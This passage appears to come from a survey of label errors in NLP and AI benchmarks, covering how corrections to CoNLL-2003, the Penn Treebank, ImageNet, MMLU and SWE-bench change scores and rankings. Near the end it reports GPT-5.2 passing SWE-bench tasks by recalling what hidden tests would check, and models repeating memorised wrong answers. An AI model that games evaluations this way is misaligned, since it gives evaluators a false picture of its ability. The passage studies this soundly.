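If the gold label gives a name the wrong type, a correct answer counts as two errors, as in the Antwerp example. If annotators overlook a name, a correct answer counts as spurious but the system has no missed mention, so the score falls about half as much. A name wrongly split in two lowers the score the most, because the system misses two gold mentions and outputs one that matches neither.

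Label errors put a rough ceiling on CoNLL-2003 scores. Reiss and colleagues judged 421 of the 5,648 test labels wrong. If all 421 are mentions labeled with the wrong type, a perfect system would match the other 5,227 and have an F1 of 5,227/5,648, or about 92.5%.

LUKE, a model that learns representations of entities as well as words, scored higher. Rueda and colleagues found that it reached 94.44% on the original labels. On the same assumption, it differed from the gold labels on about 314 mentions. Even if all of those differences were on the 421 labels that Reiss and colleagues judged wrong, LUKE must have matched at least 107 of the wrong labels.

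A model trained on the original data can score above 92.5% by learning that data's labelling conventions. Labelling the 41 home teams in fixtures as LOC, as the original annotators did, adds about 0.7 points of F1, and labelling national teams as LOC adds more. The expected score of a system that always gives the answers Reiss and colleagues prefer is therefore 92.5%, but this is not an upper limit for all systems.

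The ceiling is also approximate because the 421 errors are of several types. If all of them were missing or spurious mentions, the ceiling would be about 96%. Excluding token and sentence-boundary errors leaves 348 and gives a ceiling of 93.8%, still below LUKE's score. The true ceiling is lower if Reiss and colleagues missed errors, and higher if some of their corrections were mistaken.

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured a similar ceiling on their 400 training articles. They treated the original labels as a system's output and scored them against CleanCoNLL. The original labels had 9,644 mentions and CleanCoNLL had 9,685, with 9,129 matches, so F1 was 94.5%. F1 is the same whichever set of labels counts as gold, so a system that always gave CleanCoNLL's labels would also score 94.5% on the original ones. Wrong types made up 74% of the differences and wrong boundaries another 13%, so treating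 every error as a wrong type is a reasonable approximation, at least for this text.

The ceiling would be lower on the test set, where Rücker and Akbik changed or added 9.4% of the labels. By the same reasoning, a system that followed CleanCoNLL perfectly would score roughly 91% on the original test labels. FLERT averaged 93.94% when Rücker and Akbik trained it on the original data, partly because it had learned the conventions that they later changed.

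### A growing share of measured errors

As a model improves, wrong labels make up a larger share of its measured errors. The expected numbers per 1,000 items below assume two classes, with 3% of labels wrong at random.

| True accuracy | Model wrong, label right | Model right, label wrong | Share of measured errors due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 194 | 24 | 11% |
| 90% | 97 | 27 | 22% |
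| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% |
| 97% | 29.1 | 29.1 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 29.7 | 75% |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 100% |

Wrong labels account for half of the measured errors when the model's true error rate equals the label error rate. In the audit of FLERT on CoNLL-2003, 47% of the sampled errors were due to wrong labels, which suggests that the best models had nearly reached that point by 2023.

A model that repeats a wrong label is marked correct, so its measured errors show only some of the effect of label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines photographs from benchmarks built out of images that earlier models had got wrong. The best of 103 models scored 62.5% on the original labels and 70.5% when corrected labels were also accepted. About half of its original errors were on images with no correct label among the accepted answers. In a comparison that no longer gave credit for matching wrong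 labels, its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. That comparison turned 26% of its former errors into successes and 13% of its former successes into errors, which added about nine points and removed about eight. The original score was therefore nearly right, even though many individual answers had been graded incorrectly.

Label errors can hide real model failures, because researchers may assume that all the measured errors are noise when wrong labels cause most of them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels. They found that label errors had hidden leading language models' failures on some simple tasks, including primary-school maths problems.

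## What happened to scores and rankings when labels were corrected

Manning used rules to repair labels in the Penn Treebank, then tested how the repairs affected scores. He trained the Stanford tagger once on the original training labels and once on the repaired ones, then scored both taggers on the original and the repaired labels of the development set.

| | Scored on original labels | Scored on corrected labels |
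|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 97.28% | 97.38% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 97.21% | 97.75% |

Correcting only the labels used for scoring raised accuracy by 0.10 points, and correcting only the training labels lowered it by 0.07. Correcting both raised it by 0.47.

When the scoring labels change, a tagger gains a match wherever it gives the new tag and loses one wherever it gives the old tag. Per 100,000 tokens, the tagger trained on corrected labels gained 540 more matches than it lost, so Manning must have changed at least 540 tags. The tagger trained on the original labels gained only 100 more than it lost. If 540 tags changed and this tagger gave either the old or the new tag each time, it gave the new one about 320 times and the old one about 220 times. It had learned many of the treebank's mistakes. Training on corrected labels stopped the tagger from repeating those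 mistakes, but the original scoring labels still contained them, so scoring with those labels counted the tagger's correct tags as errors in those places.

On the final test set, correcting both sets of labels raised accuracy from 97.32% to 97.67%, which removed about 13% of the measured errors. The share of sentences with every tag correct rose from 56.9% to 61.8%. This increase is much larger because a single wrong tag makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If errors were independent, the same change in accuracy would raise the chance of tagging every token correctly in a 24-token sentence from 52% to 57%.

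Better training labels can raise scores on an uncorrected test set if the training and test sets don't share the same mistakes. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had language models relabel SemCor, a corpus widely used to train programs that choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They retrained three older programs on the new labels without changing the programs' designs. Scores rose by several F1 points on test sets that weren't relabelled for the experiment. Those test sets come from a separate series of competitions, so learning SemCor's particular mistakes probably helped a program little there. On CoNLL-2003, Wang and colleagues found that giving suspicious training sentences less weight added about 0.3 F1 points to each of three models on the original test set.

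In an experiment with the treebank's function tags, Blaheta changed only the labels used for scoring. After 235 corrections to one section, the F1 of Blaheta's program rose from 95.70 to 96.16 on grammatical tags such as subject, and from 78.94 to 81.42 on tags such as time and place. For the second group, precision rose by four points and recall by only one, because annotators had often forgotten a tag that the program included.

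### Corrections that kept the CoNLL-2003 guidelines

Stanislawek and colleagues rescored five models after correcting only the test labels they were sure about. Every score rose, with gains ranging from 0.60 points for the Stanford model to 0.96 for Flair. On CoNLL++, which has more corrections, Wang and colleagues found gains of 0.83 to 1.22 points for six models.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences to make ReCoNLL. They retrained four models, which gained 0.75 to 0.86 points. That is nearly as much as on CoNLL++, though ReCoNLL changes only about a third as many test tokens. This is probably because Fu and colleagues looked for names that rarely or never had their test label in the training set, and models trained on this corpus do badly on such names. Before the corrections, their best model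 had an F1 of 93.03 overall but 73.58 on names labelled only as other types in the training set.

The largest gains without retraining came from CoNLL#, which also repairs sentence boundaries throughout the test set. Rueda and colleagues had trained three strong models on the original data.

| Model | Original test set | CoNLL# | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLERT | 93.64 | 95.98 | 2.34 |
| ASP-T0-3B | 93.88 | 96.50 | 2.62 |
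| LUKE | 94.44 | 97.10 | 2.66 |

All three models gained about three points on sports tables, where the original software had split many headlines in two. LUKE's recall also rose on names absent from the training set, from 91.88% to 94.64%. Economic news remained the hardest subject, with an F1 of 92.67 for LUKE.

These scores are a rough outside check on Rücker and Akbik's audit, in which they attributed 47% of FLERT's measured errors to the gold label. FLERT's shortfall from a perfect F1 score shrank from 6.36 points to 4.02 on CoNLL#, a reduction of 37%. Relabeling national teams cannot explain this reduction, because CoNLL# keeps them as LOC. Most of the labels that Rücker and Akbik blamed therefore seem to have been wrong under the old guidelines too. The comparison is approximate because the two research teams trained FLERT separately and a shortfall in F1 is not a count of errors.

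### Corrections that changed the conventions

All 16 entries from the 2003 competition scored lower on CoNLL-CODAIT than on the original corpus, by 0.17 to 1.34 points. Reiss and colleagues could not retrain these programs because they had only the saved output, but they then trained three newer models on both versions of the corpus.

| Training labels | Test labels | Flair | Pooled Flair | BERT |
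|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 91.65 | 93.22 | 91.73 |
| Original | Corrected | 91.42 | 92.56 | 91.63 |
| Corrected | Original | 90.96 | 92.56 | 92.68 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 92.27 | 94.04 | 92.56 |

Pooled Flair, a variant of Flair that also stores learned information about each word, shows the same pattern as Manning's tagger, but more strongly. Correcting either the training or the test labels alone lowered its score by 0.66 points, while correcting both raised it by 0.82. BERT is an exception, because training it on corrected labels added 0.95 points on the original test labels, where one would expect a loss. The paper gives a single score for each combination, so chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason. In the CoNLL++ experiment, the standard deviation between runs of the same model ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 points.

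Rücker and Akbik later trained four models on each of several versions of CoNLL-2003. They averaged results over three runs for most models and two for ACE, which combines several pre-trained representations of a word. The Biaffine model treats every span of up to five words as a possible name.

| Model | Original | CoNLL++ | CoNLL-CODAIT | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.77 | 93.75 | 92.92 | 94.21 |
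| ACE | 93.56 | 94.77 | 93.48 | 95.89 |
| Biaffine | 93.84 | 95.00 | 94.34 | 97.08 |
| FLERT | 93.94 | 95.28 | 94.32 | 96.98 |

Training on CoNLL-CODAIT helped less here than in the earlier experiment, and ACE's score fell slightly. One possible reason is that CoNLL-CODAIT labels national teams inconsistently, so models have no consistent rule to learn. On CleanCoNLL, which applies the new rule throughout, the best two models scored about 97.

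The gap between the weakest and strongest models widened from 1.17 points on the original data to 2.87 on CleanCoNLL. Random label errors make gaps look smaller, but if 9.4% of the original labels were wrong at random among four types, removing the errors would widen the gap to only about 1.3 points. The new conventions may account for some of the rest. Under the old rule, a model could label *Japan* LOC whether it meant the country or the football team. CleanCoNLL requires the model to tell them apart, which favours models that make better use of context. For example, FLERT uses the surrounding sentences, whereas Rücker and Akbik ran ACE on one sentence at a time.

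### Why scores rise in one study and fall in another

| Corrected labels | Models | Trained on corrected data | National teams | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanislawek and colleagues | 5 | No | LOC | +0.60 to +0.96 |
| CoNLL++ | 6 | No | LOC | +0.83 to +1.22 |
| CoNLL# | 3 | No | LOC | +2.34 to +2.66 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT, 2003 entries | 16 | No | Mostly ORG | −1.34 to −0.17 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT, newer models | 3 | No | Mostly ORG | −0.66 to −0.10 |
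| CoNLL-CODAIT, newer models | 3 | Yes | Mostly ORG | +0.62 to +0.83 |
| CleanCoNLL | 4 | Yes | ORG | +1.44 to +3.24 |

Scores rose, even without retraining, when the correctors fixed labeling mistakes but kept the old conventions, and fell when they changed conventions the models had learned.

Suppose a test set has 5,000 mentions and a model outputs 5,000, of which 4,650 match, for an F1 of 93.0. Reviewers correct 100 labeling mistakes. The model had given the right answer on 80 of these and repeated the wrong label on 10, for a net gain of 70 matches. The reviewers also change 150 national teams from LOC to ORG. The model learned LOC in training and labeled 140 of the teams that way and 5 as ORG, for a net loss of 135 matches. F1 falls to 91.7, although the model's answers haven't changed and the test set has 100 fewer mistakes. If researchers retrain the model on the new convention and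 it labels 130 of the teams ORG, F1 rises to 94.2.

CleanCoNLL also shows how much a single labelling convention can affect scores. Rücker and Akbik scored the same four models on the intermediate version, in which adjectives such as *Italian* took the type of whatever they referred to. Returning these adjectives to MISC raised F1 by between 0.20 points for FLERT and 0.94 for Flair. Both rules are valid, but MISC is easier to learn because a model can often recognise an adjective from its form. Labelling *Italian* in "Italian team mate" as ORG requires inferring that the word refers to a football team.

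A higher score on a corrected dataset is weak evidence that the new labels are more accurate, because consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right. The manual check of 100 sentences is better evidence of CleanCoNLL's accuracy.

### Rankings on the corrected test sets

In the scores that Reiss and colleagues report, five of the 16 entries from 2003 changed places after the test set was corrected, although they state that the ranking did not change.

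| Entry | Original F1 | Original place | Corrected F1 | Corrected place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrerasa | 85.00 | 5 | 84.20 | 6 |
| curran | 84.89 | 6 | 84.38 | 5 |
| carrerasb | 84.30 | 8 | 83.27 | 10 |
| mccallum | 84.04 | 9 | 83.56 | 8 |
| bender | 83.92 | 10 | 83.47 | 9 |

The top four entries and the bottom six kept their places. The entries that changed places had close scores. *carrerasa* had led *curran* by 0.11 points, or roughly six mentions, and now trails it by 0.18. The original lead was too small to support a firm conclusion, so the reversal matters little, but it shows that correcting about 7% of the labels can reorder systems a few tenths of a point apart.

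Two models that had nearly tied on the original CoNLL-2003 test set scored further apart on CoNLL++, the corrected version. LSTM-CRF rose from 90.64 to 91.47, and LSTM-CNNs-CRF, which reads the letters of each word differently, rose from 90.65 to 91.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that the corrected test set may distinguish better between models, but the evidence is thin. The second model's scores varied widely across its five runs, and the new gap of 0.40 points is only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance.

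The top two models swapped places on CleanCoNLL. FLERT led Biaffine by 0.10 points on the original data and trailed it by 0.10 on the corrected data. The original lead was well within the variation between runs. Biaffine's lead on the corrected data is stronger evidence of a difference because scores varied much less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02 instead of 0.27 and 0.18. But three runs is a small sample, and the standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training, not the choice of test articles.

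Rankings moved much more on BIRD, where around a third of the gold database queries may be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports scores for 16 systems on a subset of the development questions before and after correction. Twelve systems scored higher afterwards. On average, a system gained credit for 16.4 answers and lost it for 8.0. Systems moved by an average of five places, and MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th. Two systems that had been near the top moved down. The corrections to CoNLL-2003 affected a far smaller share of the labels, and they raised or lowered most models' scores by similar amounts.

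A high error rate does not always change model rankings much, though. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting the photographs' labels changed the models' accuracy more than their ranking.

None of these experiments rescored models on a corrected Stanford Sentiment Treebank, so the evidence for that dataset is limited to calculations from the few labels that DynaSent's workers reversed.

### Large and small models on images

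*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* makes the best-known claim about label errors and rankings, which concerns photographs. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller compared 34 models on ImageNet before and after correcting labels. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed. But on the 1,428 images for which crowdworkers had agreed on a different label, NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

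Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller suggest that larger models are better at learning the patterns in label errors and so repeat more of them. To see when this would affect a choice between models, they randomly removed correctly labelled images, which increased the mislabelled share of the test set. When that share had risen from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after the mislabelled share rose by about five percentage points.

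The reversal on CIFAR-10 is fragile because crowdworkers had agreed on a new label for only 18 of its images. On ImageNet, some of the smaller models' advantage may come from how the images were chosen. The program that flagged them used a ResNet-50, and each corrected label was one that this network had suggested and the workers had accepted. The selected images therefore tended to be ones that a ResNet-50 labeled correctly and the gold label got wrong. Among the 34 models, ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second on these images, and ResNet-18 has a similar design. The rankings on the original and corrected labels also tend to oppose each other, since an answer that matches the wrong label cannot match the corrected one.

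Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did not repeat the experiment on text. When Stanislawek and colleagues corrected errors in CoNLL-2003, the strongest of their five models gained the most and the weakest gained the least, which is, if anything, the opposite of what Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found. But the five models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not settle whether larger language models learn more of a dataset's errors.

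### Fixed and corrected test sets

One reason not to change a test set is to keep scores on it comparable. The winner of the 2003 competition scored 88.76 on the original labels, and LUKE later scored 94.44. Comparing the winner's score with LUKE's 97.10 on CoNLL# instead would show a gain of 8.3 points, almost a third of which came from changing the labels. The winner would presumably also have scored higher on CoNLL#, but finding out by how much would require rescoring its output.

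Researchers can solve much of this problem by keeping that output. Reiss and colleagues could rescore the 2003 entries 17 years later because the competition had saved their output. Philippov and colleagues score the same output against three successive versions of their gold labels, which separates the effect of a correction from the effect of a better model. Researchers can also report results on both the old and the new labels, as Blaheta recommends.

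A more serious worry is that people who correct labels will fit them to their own models. Someone who looks for label errors only among a program's measured errors will find wrong labels that differ from the program's output but miss those that match it. Blaheta's most common correction to a function tag was to replace the treebank's tag with the program's answer. Blaheta acknowledges the problem and predicts that later corrections by other people will tend to lower the first researcher's score.

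Correctors also have to read the test set, which researchers are not supposed to look at while they develop a program. Blaheta's solution is to correct a development section instead, publish every change, and assume that correcting the test set would bring a similar improvement. Stanislawek and colleagues corrected the test set but released only a small part of their corrections, to keep other researchers from tuning models on the full set. As a result, no one else can check most of the changes.

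Manning argued that the largest opportunity for progress in tagging lay in improving the linguistic description behind the labels. Manning's results support this. On the original development labels, the tagger with the better training data scored 97.21%, while the other scored 97.28%, so a researcher who trusted those labels would have rejected the improvement. Manning's rule-based repairs also carried less risk of favouring one tagger, because a rule changes every tag that fits its pattern, including those the tagger had repeated.

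The reply is strongest when the labels are clearly wrong. Manning also accepted that some words may not fit any single part of speech, and that a convention can make their tags consistent with little basis in linguistics. Changing such a convention makes old and new scores harder to compare without making the labels more accurate.

Blaheta favoured correcting test labels but opposed correcting training labels. Most corpora contain errors, so a program's results after training on one perfected corpus may not predict how it will do elsewhere. That is a good reason to keep the original training set when comparing learning methods under ordinary conditions. Manning's experiment suggests, however, that correcting the training labels is worthwhile if the aim is to build the most accurate tagger.

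Leaving labels unchanged can also let errors spread. Land and Bikel point out that developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the wrong labels. Rücker and Akbik instead keep CleanCoNLL in a public repository where other researchers can propose corrections and discuss unclear cases. Anyone who reports a score on a dataset that changes this way has to state which version they used.

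## Scoring language models that were not trained on the dataset

A general language model can mark the names in a CoNLL-2003 article from written instructions, without training on the dataset. Researchers call this *zero-shot* testing. A model trained on CoNLL-2003 has learned the dataset's conventions and some of its mistakes. A zero-shot model has not, so it loses points where a gold label is wrong or follows a rule that the instructions leave out.

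In "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title", the gold label for *Japan* is LOC under the convention for national teams. A trained model predicts LOC because its training data includes many such cases. A zero-shot model given only the names of the four types may well predict ORG, since a football team is an organisation. That counts as two errors, a false positive for ORG and a false negative for LOC, even though the model correctly treated *Japan* as a team.

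The table compares two imaginary models on a test set of 5,000 mentions.

| Gold labels | Number | Matches, trained model | Matches, zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| National teams labelled LOC | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| Plain mistakes | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| All others | 4,750 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,770 | 4,610 |

If each model outputs 5,000 mentions, the trained model has an F1 of 95.4 and the zero-shot model 92.2. The two do equally well on undisputed labels. The trained model gets 160 more matches, 130 from following the dataset's annotation convention and 30 from repeating its labeling mistakes.

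The opposite can happen if a language model's training text included web pages with the test set and its labels. The model may then repeat wrong labels from memory, even though nobody meant to train it on the dataset.

### Zero-shot scores on CoNLL-2003

*DE-NER* (2026) reports that, with a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.6 on CoNLL-2003 and GPT-4o mini scored 75.5. The best models trained on the dataset score about 94. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are old, and newer language models would presumably do better. The paper also gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 for each type of name, both with the simple prompt and with a method that gets the answer through a dialogue.

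| | PER | LOC | ORG | MISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 91.2 | 72.1 | 58.9 | 21.2 |
| Dialogue | 93.7 | 72.9 | 63.1 | 49.6 |

One would expect roughly this pattern if annotation conventions were lowering the model's score. Person names need few special rules, and the number of them hardly changed when Rücker and Akbik re-annotated the corpus. Location and organisation labels depend on the rules for teams, and MISC is a leftover category whose contents are hard to guess from its name. But organisations may also be harder to recognise.

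Rücker and Akbik's intermediate version, which has a different rule for adjectives, gives a rough idea of how much a difference in conventions can lower a score. Since 14.9% of its labels differed from the original, a careful annotator who followed its rules would score only about 85 on the original labels. GPT-4o mini scored about nine points lower than that, so conventions of this kind probably explain only part of its shortfall.

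Scores also depend on the prompting method. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025) lists CoNLL-2003 scores for four earlier prompting methods, ranging from 50.1 to 72.5, with the simplest method scoring highest. Label errors in the dataset could not plausibly cause a difference that large.

Nobody seems to have published zero-shot scores on CleanCoNLL or the other corrected versions, or checked a zero-shot model's measured errors by hand, as Rücker and Akbik did for FLERT. The closest evidence comes from Arabic. *CLEANANERCorp* (2024) describes four models that were trained on the English CoNLL-2003 data and then labelled Arabic text without any Arabic training examples. Correcting the Arabic test labels raised their F1 by 2 to 11 points. By entity type, F1 rose from 8 to 57 on MISC but fell from 68 to 65 on locations. The paper attributes the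 improvement to labels that are more consistent with CoNLL-2003, so much of the gain probably came from matching conventions rather than correcting mistakes.

### Adding the rules to the prompt

A zero-shot model may not follow annotation rules even when it is given them. *Universal NER v2* (2026) gave GPT and Gemini models the same guidelines as its human annotators. On one English test set, people marked 682 names and GPT marked 1,262, apparently because it included generic references to organisations. Even if GPT had found all 682, its F1 could not have exceeded 2 × 682 / (682 + 1,262), or about 70%. The models also failed to follow a rule to label geopolitical entities as organisations instead of locations. CoNLL-2003 has nearly the opposite rule, so a model that always labels country names the same way will score lower on one dataset or the other. Failing to follow a rule that is in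 the instructions is a model error, not a label error.

Examples may work better than rules. In *IntLawNER* (2026), which covers names in international law, five worked examples raised every model's F1. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 0.5 points, but Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.8 and moved from near the bottom to second place. *IntLawNER* attributes the gains to the examples showing where a mention should begin and end, not to their making up for a missing ability. That is plausible, since five examples are too few to teach a model much about law.

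*DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) simulated the pilot round of a human annotation project. Several language models acted as annotators and others as supervisors, and disagreements between the annotators guided revisions to the instructions. Across 18 benchmarks, the method narrowed the gap between zero-shot and trained systems by more than 11 F1 points.

For SST-2 the penalty should be much smaller, because the task has few hidden rules. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers, who had seen only 20 practice examples, matched 97.8% of its gold labels by majority vote. SST-5 does have a hidden rule, since its classes come from averaged slider positions, which a model has no way to know. Published zero-shot scores on SST-5 can be too low to reveal such effects. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 across the five classes of between 14 and 24,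 depending on how the researchers turned its output into a label.

### A trained model that fell from second place to eighth

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of the asymmetry. It uses four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark in which each item has a source text, a second text, and a label for whether the second is factually consistent with the first. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The gold label, "inconsistent", is wrong.

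The researchers drew 160 items from each dataset and ran every item through GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the probabilities to get a single answer for each item. Two of the researchers then separately judged the items for which this answer differed from the gold label. They worked in shuffled order without seeing either label, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

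| Dataset | Kind of text | Models differed from gold label | Gold label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages amount to about 182 disputes and 84 label errors among the 640 items, so the gold label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes. The models' confidence helped to identify the label errors, since more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong when the models gave their answer a probability above 95%.

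Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models on the original and the corrected labels. Seven were zero-shot. The other two were versions of DeBERTa, a smaller language model, which they had trained on other items from the same four datasets. One of these versions had first been trained on natural language inference, a closely related task.

| Model | Trained on these datasets | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
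|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | No | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 | No | 71% | 81% |
| Mistral v0.3 | No | 62% | 68% |
| Llama 3 | No | 52% | 55% |
| DeBERTa, inference first | Yes | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 76% | 73% |

Plain DeBERTa scored three points above GPT-4 on the original labels but ten points below it on the corrected ones. DeBERTa had apparently learned that "consistent" was a rare answer. Among items with correct gold labels, 36% were consistent, and DeBERTa answered "consistent" for 35%. Among items with wrong gold labels, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa still answered "consistent" for only 36%.

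In the paper's ranking by ROC AUC, GPT-4 is first after the correction, and plain DeBERTa falls from second to eighth. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a consistent item a higher probability of consistency than an inconsistent one. By accuracy, the version of DeBERTa with the extra training stays ahead of GPT-4, 87% to 83%. The correction therefore removed most of that model's lead but did not show that zero-shot models are the best choice for the task.

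### Failures that remained in cleaned benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know whether leading models could answer easy questions correctly every time. Researchers had stopped using many older benchmarks because models scored around 95% on them, and assumed the remaining errors were mostly noise. Vendrow and colleagues sampled questions from 15 such benchmarks, gave each question to several models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong.

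They replaced wrong answers in the benchmarks. One problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its official answer was 2. They removed questions that had no clear answer, such as one in which a farm has ten stalls at first and twenty later. In the 14 text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and replaced only 26 answers. Label errors in the strict sense thus affected less than 1% of questions, and most of the flaws were in the questions.

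These faults caused at least 75% of the models' measured errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, the average number of errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so the assumption that the errors were noise was badly wrong for that test.

Some of the remaining failures followed patterns. One question says that someone stirred coffee with a pen and it "got full of ink", then asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models got this wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly to get a whole number of buses, then rounded up to one more. In similar problems written to test this, it made the same mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first one in over 85% of cases.

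Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, and later models may not make the same mistakes. The method still applies to later models, because only a test set with almost no label errors can distinguish a model that fails once in a hundred questions from one that never fails.

### Similar faults in newer benchmarks

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, contain an error. Errors include unclear questions and questions with several right answers. Fourteen experts examined 100 random questions from each subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 were faulty.

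The paper also reports large changes in ranking, which need careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first in virology when only the sound questions counted, but the old rank comes from a long public leaderboard and the new one from a group of ten models. Within that group, Llama rose from eighth to a tie for first with three others. Only 43 questions were left, so a single answer separated first place from fifth. In another subject, GPT-4's score dropped from 91% to 43%. Removing bad questions could cause that drop only if at least 84% of the questions were bad, so some other difference between the two tests must be responsible.

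In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a reported problem in real software, and hidden tests of the fix serve as the gold label. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for unrequested features.

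The audit covered only problems that had proved difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 or so problems in that 59.4% are still 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now marks the benchmark as flawed, cites Epoch's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) had maintainers review patches that passed the tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

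OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Writing harder questions does not prevent such faults. Experts wrote and vetted the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath, but a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025) reports that correcting a multilingual set of school maths problems and changing how numbers were read from the models' replies reversed the researchers' initial conclusions.

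### Wrong answers from memory

Language models can learn a benchmark's answers from the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions and found that most of the contaminated items appeared with their answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test data to a model's training text. The models memorized the examples and scored higher as a result, especially when the models were larger or the test data was repeated more often in training.

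If a dataset's recorded answer is wrong, a model that repeats it gets credit it should not. OpenAI found a clear case of this in SWE-bench Verified. The tests for one task need a setting called *edit_only*, which the description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

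The evidence from MMLU is weaker. Gema and colleagues found that models matched the official answers about as often, or more often, on faulty law and formal logic questions as on sound ones, and suggest that the models had memorised the answers. But many of the law questions are faulty only because they do not name a country, and a model that applies American law can reach the official answer without having memorised it. One faulty logic question has two equivalent formulas among its options, both correct, so a model that solves it has an even chance of picking the official one.

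Contamination does not always have a large effect. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compares scores on a well-known set of maths problems with scores on new problems of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new ones, but many of the best models showed little or no drop.

The Penn Treebank, CoNLL-2003 and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank have all been available for more than a decade, so language models may have been trained on parts of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 of 21 on MISC suggests that it could not reproduce most of the CoNLL-2003 labels, at least with that prompt. Wrong labels would be a good test of whether newer models have memorized the data. For example, a model that labels the city of Durban as a person, as CoNLL-2003 does, is probably repeating the dataset, because little else would lead it to that answer.

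If a language model in the study by Nahum and colleagues had memorised the original labels, it would have repeated their errors and gained less from the corrections, which would have weakened the main result.

### Do corrections favour the models that found the errors?

Using a language model to select labels for rechecking can bias the corrected labels in the model's favour, even if the reviewers are careful and impartial. Nahum and colleagues' experts rechecked only items where the combined answer of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differed from the gold label. With two classes, changing such a label always makes it match the models' answer. The accuracy of the combined answer could therefore only rise, and it went from about 72% to about 85%.

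Nobody rechecked the other 458 items, where the models agreed with the gold label. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the models were wrong on those items too, and their true accuracy was about 81%. The zero-shot models' true accuracy was probably still higher than their original scores, but lower than their corrected scores.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software agents built on a language model and teams of five engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks. The engineers classed 34.1% of the benchmark as broken, compared with 27.4% in the agent-based review. The largest difference concerned tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. Such tests raise a model's score, so a search that starts from a model's failures is likely to miss them.

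Nahum and colleagues hid the labels from reviewers, and OpenAI's engineers formed their own judgement before they saw the automated analysis. Both practices guard against reviewers deferring to the model, but neither changes which items get checked.

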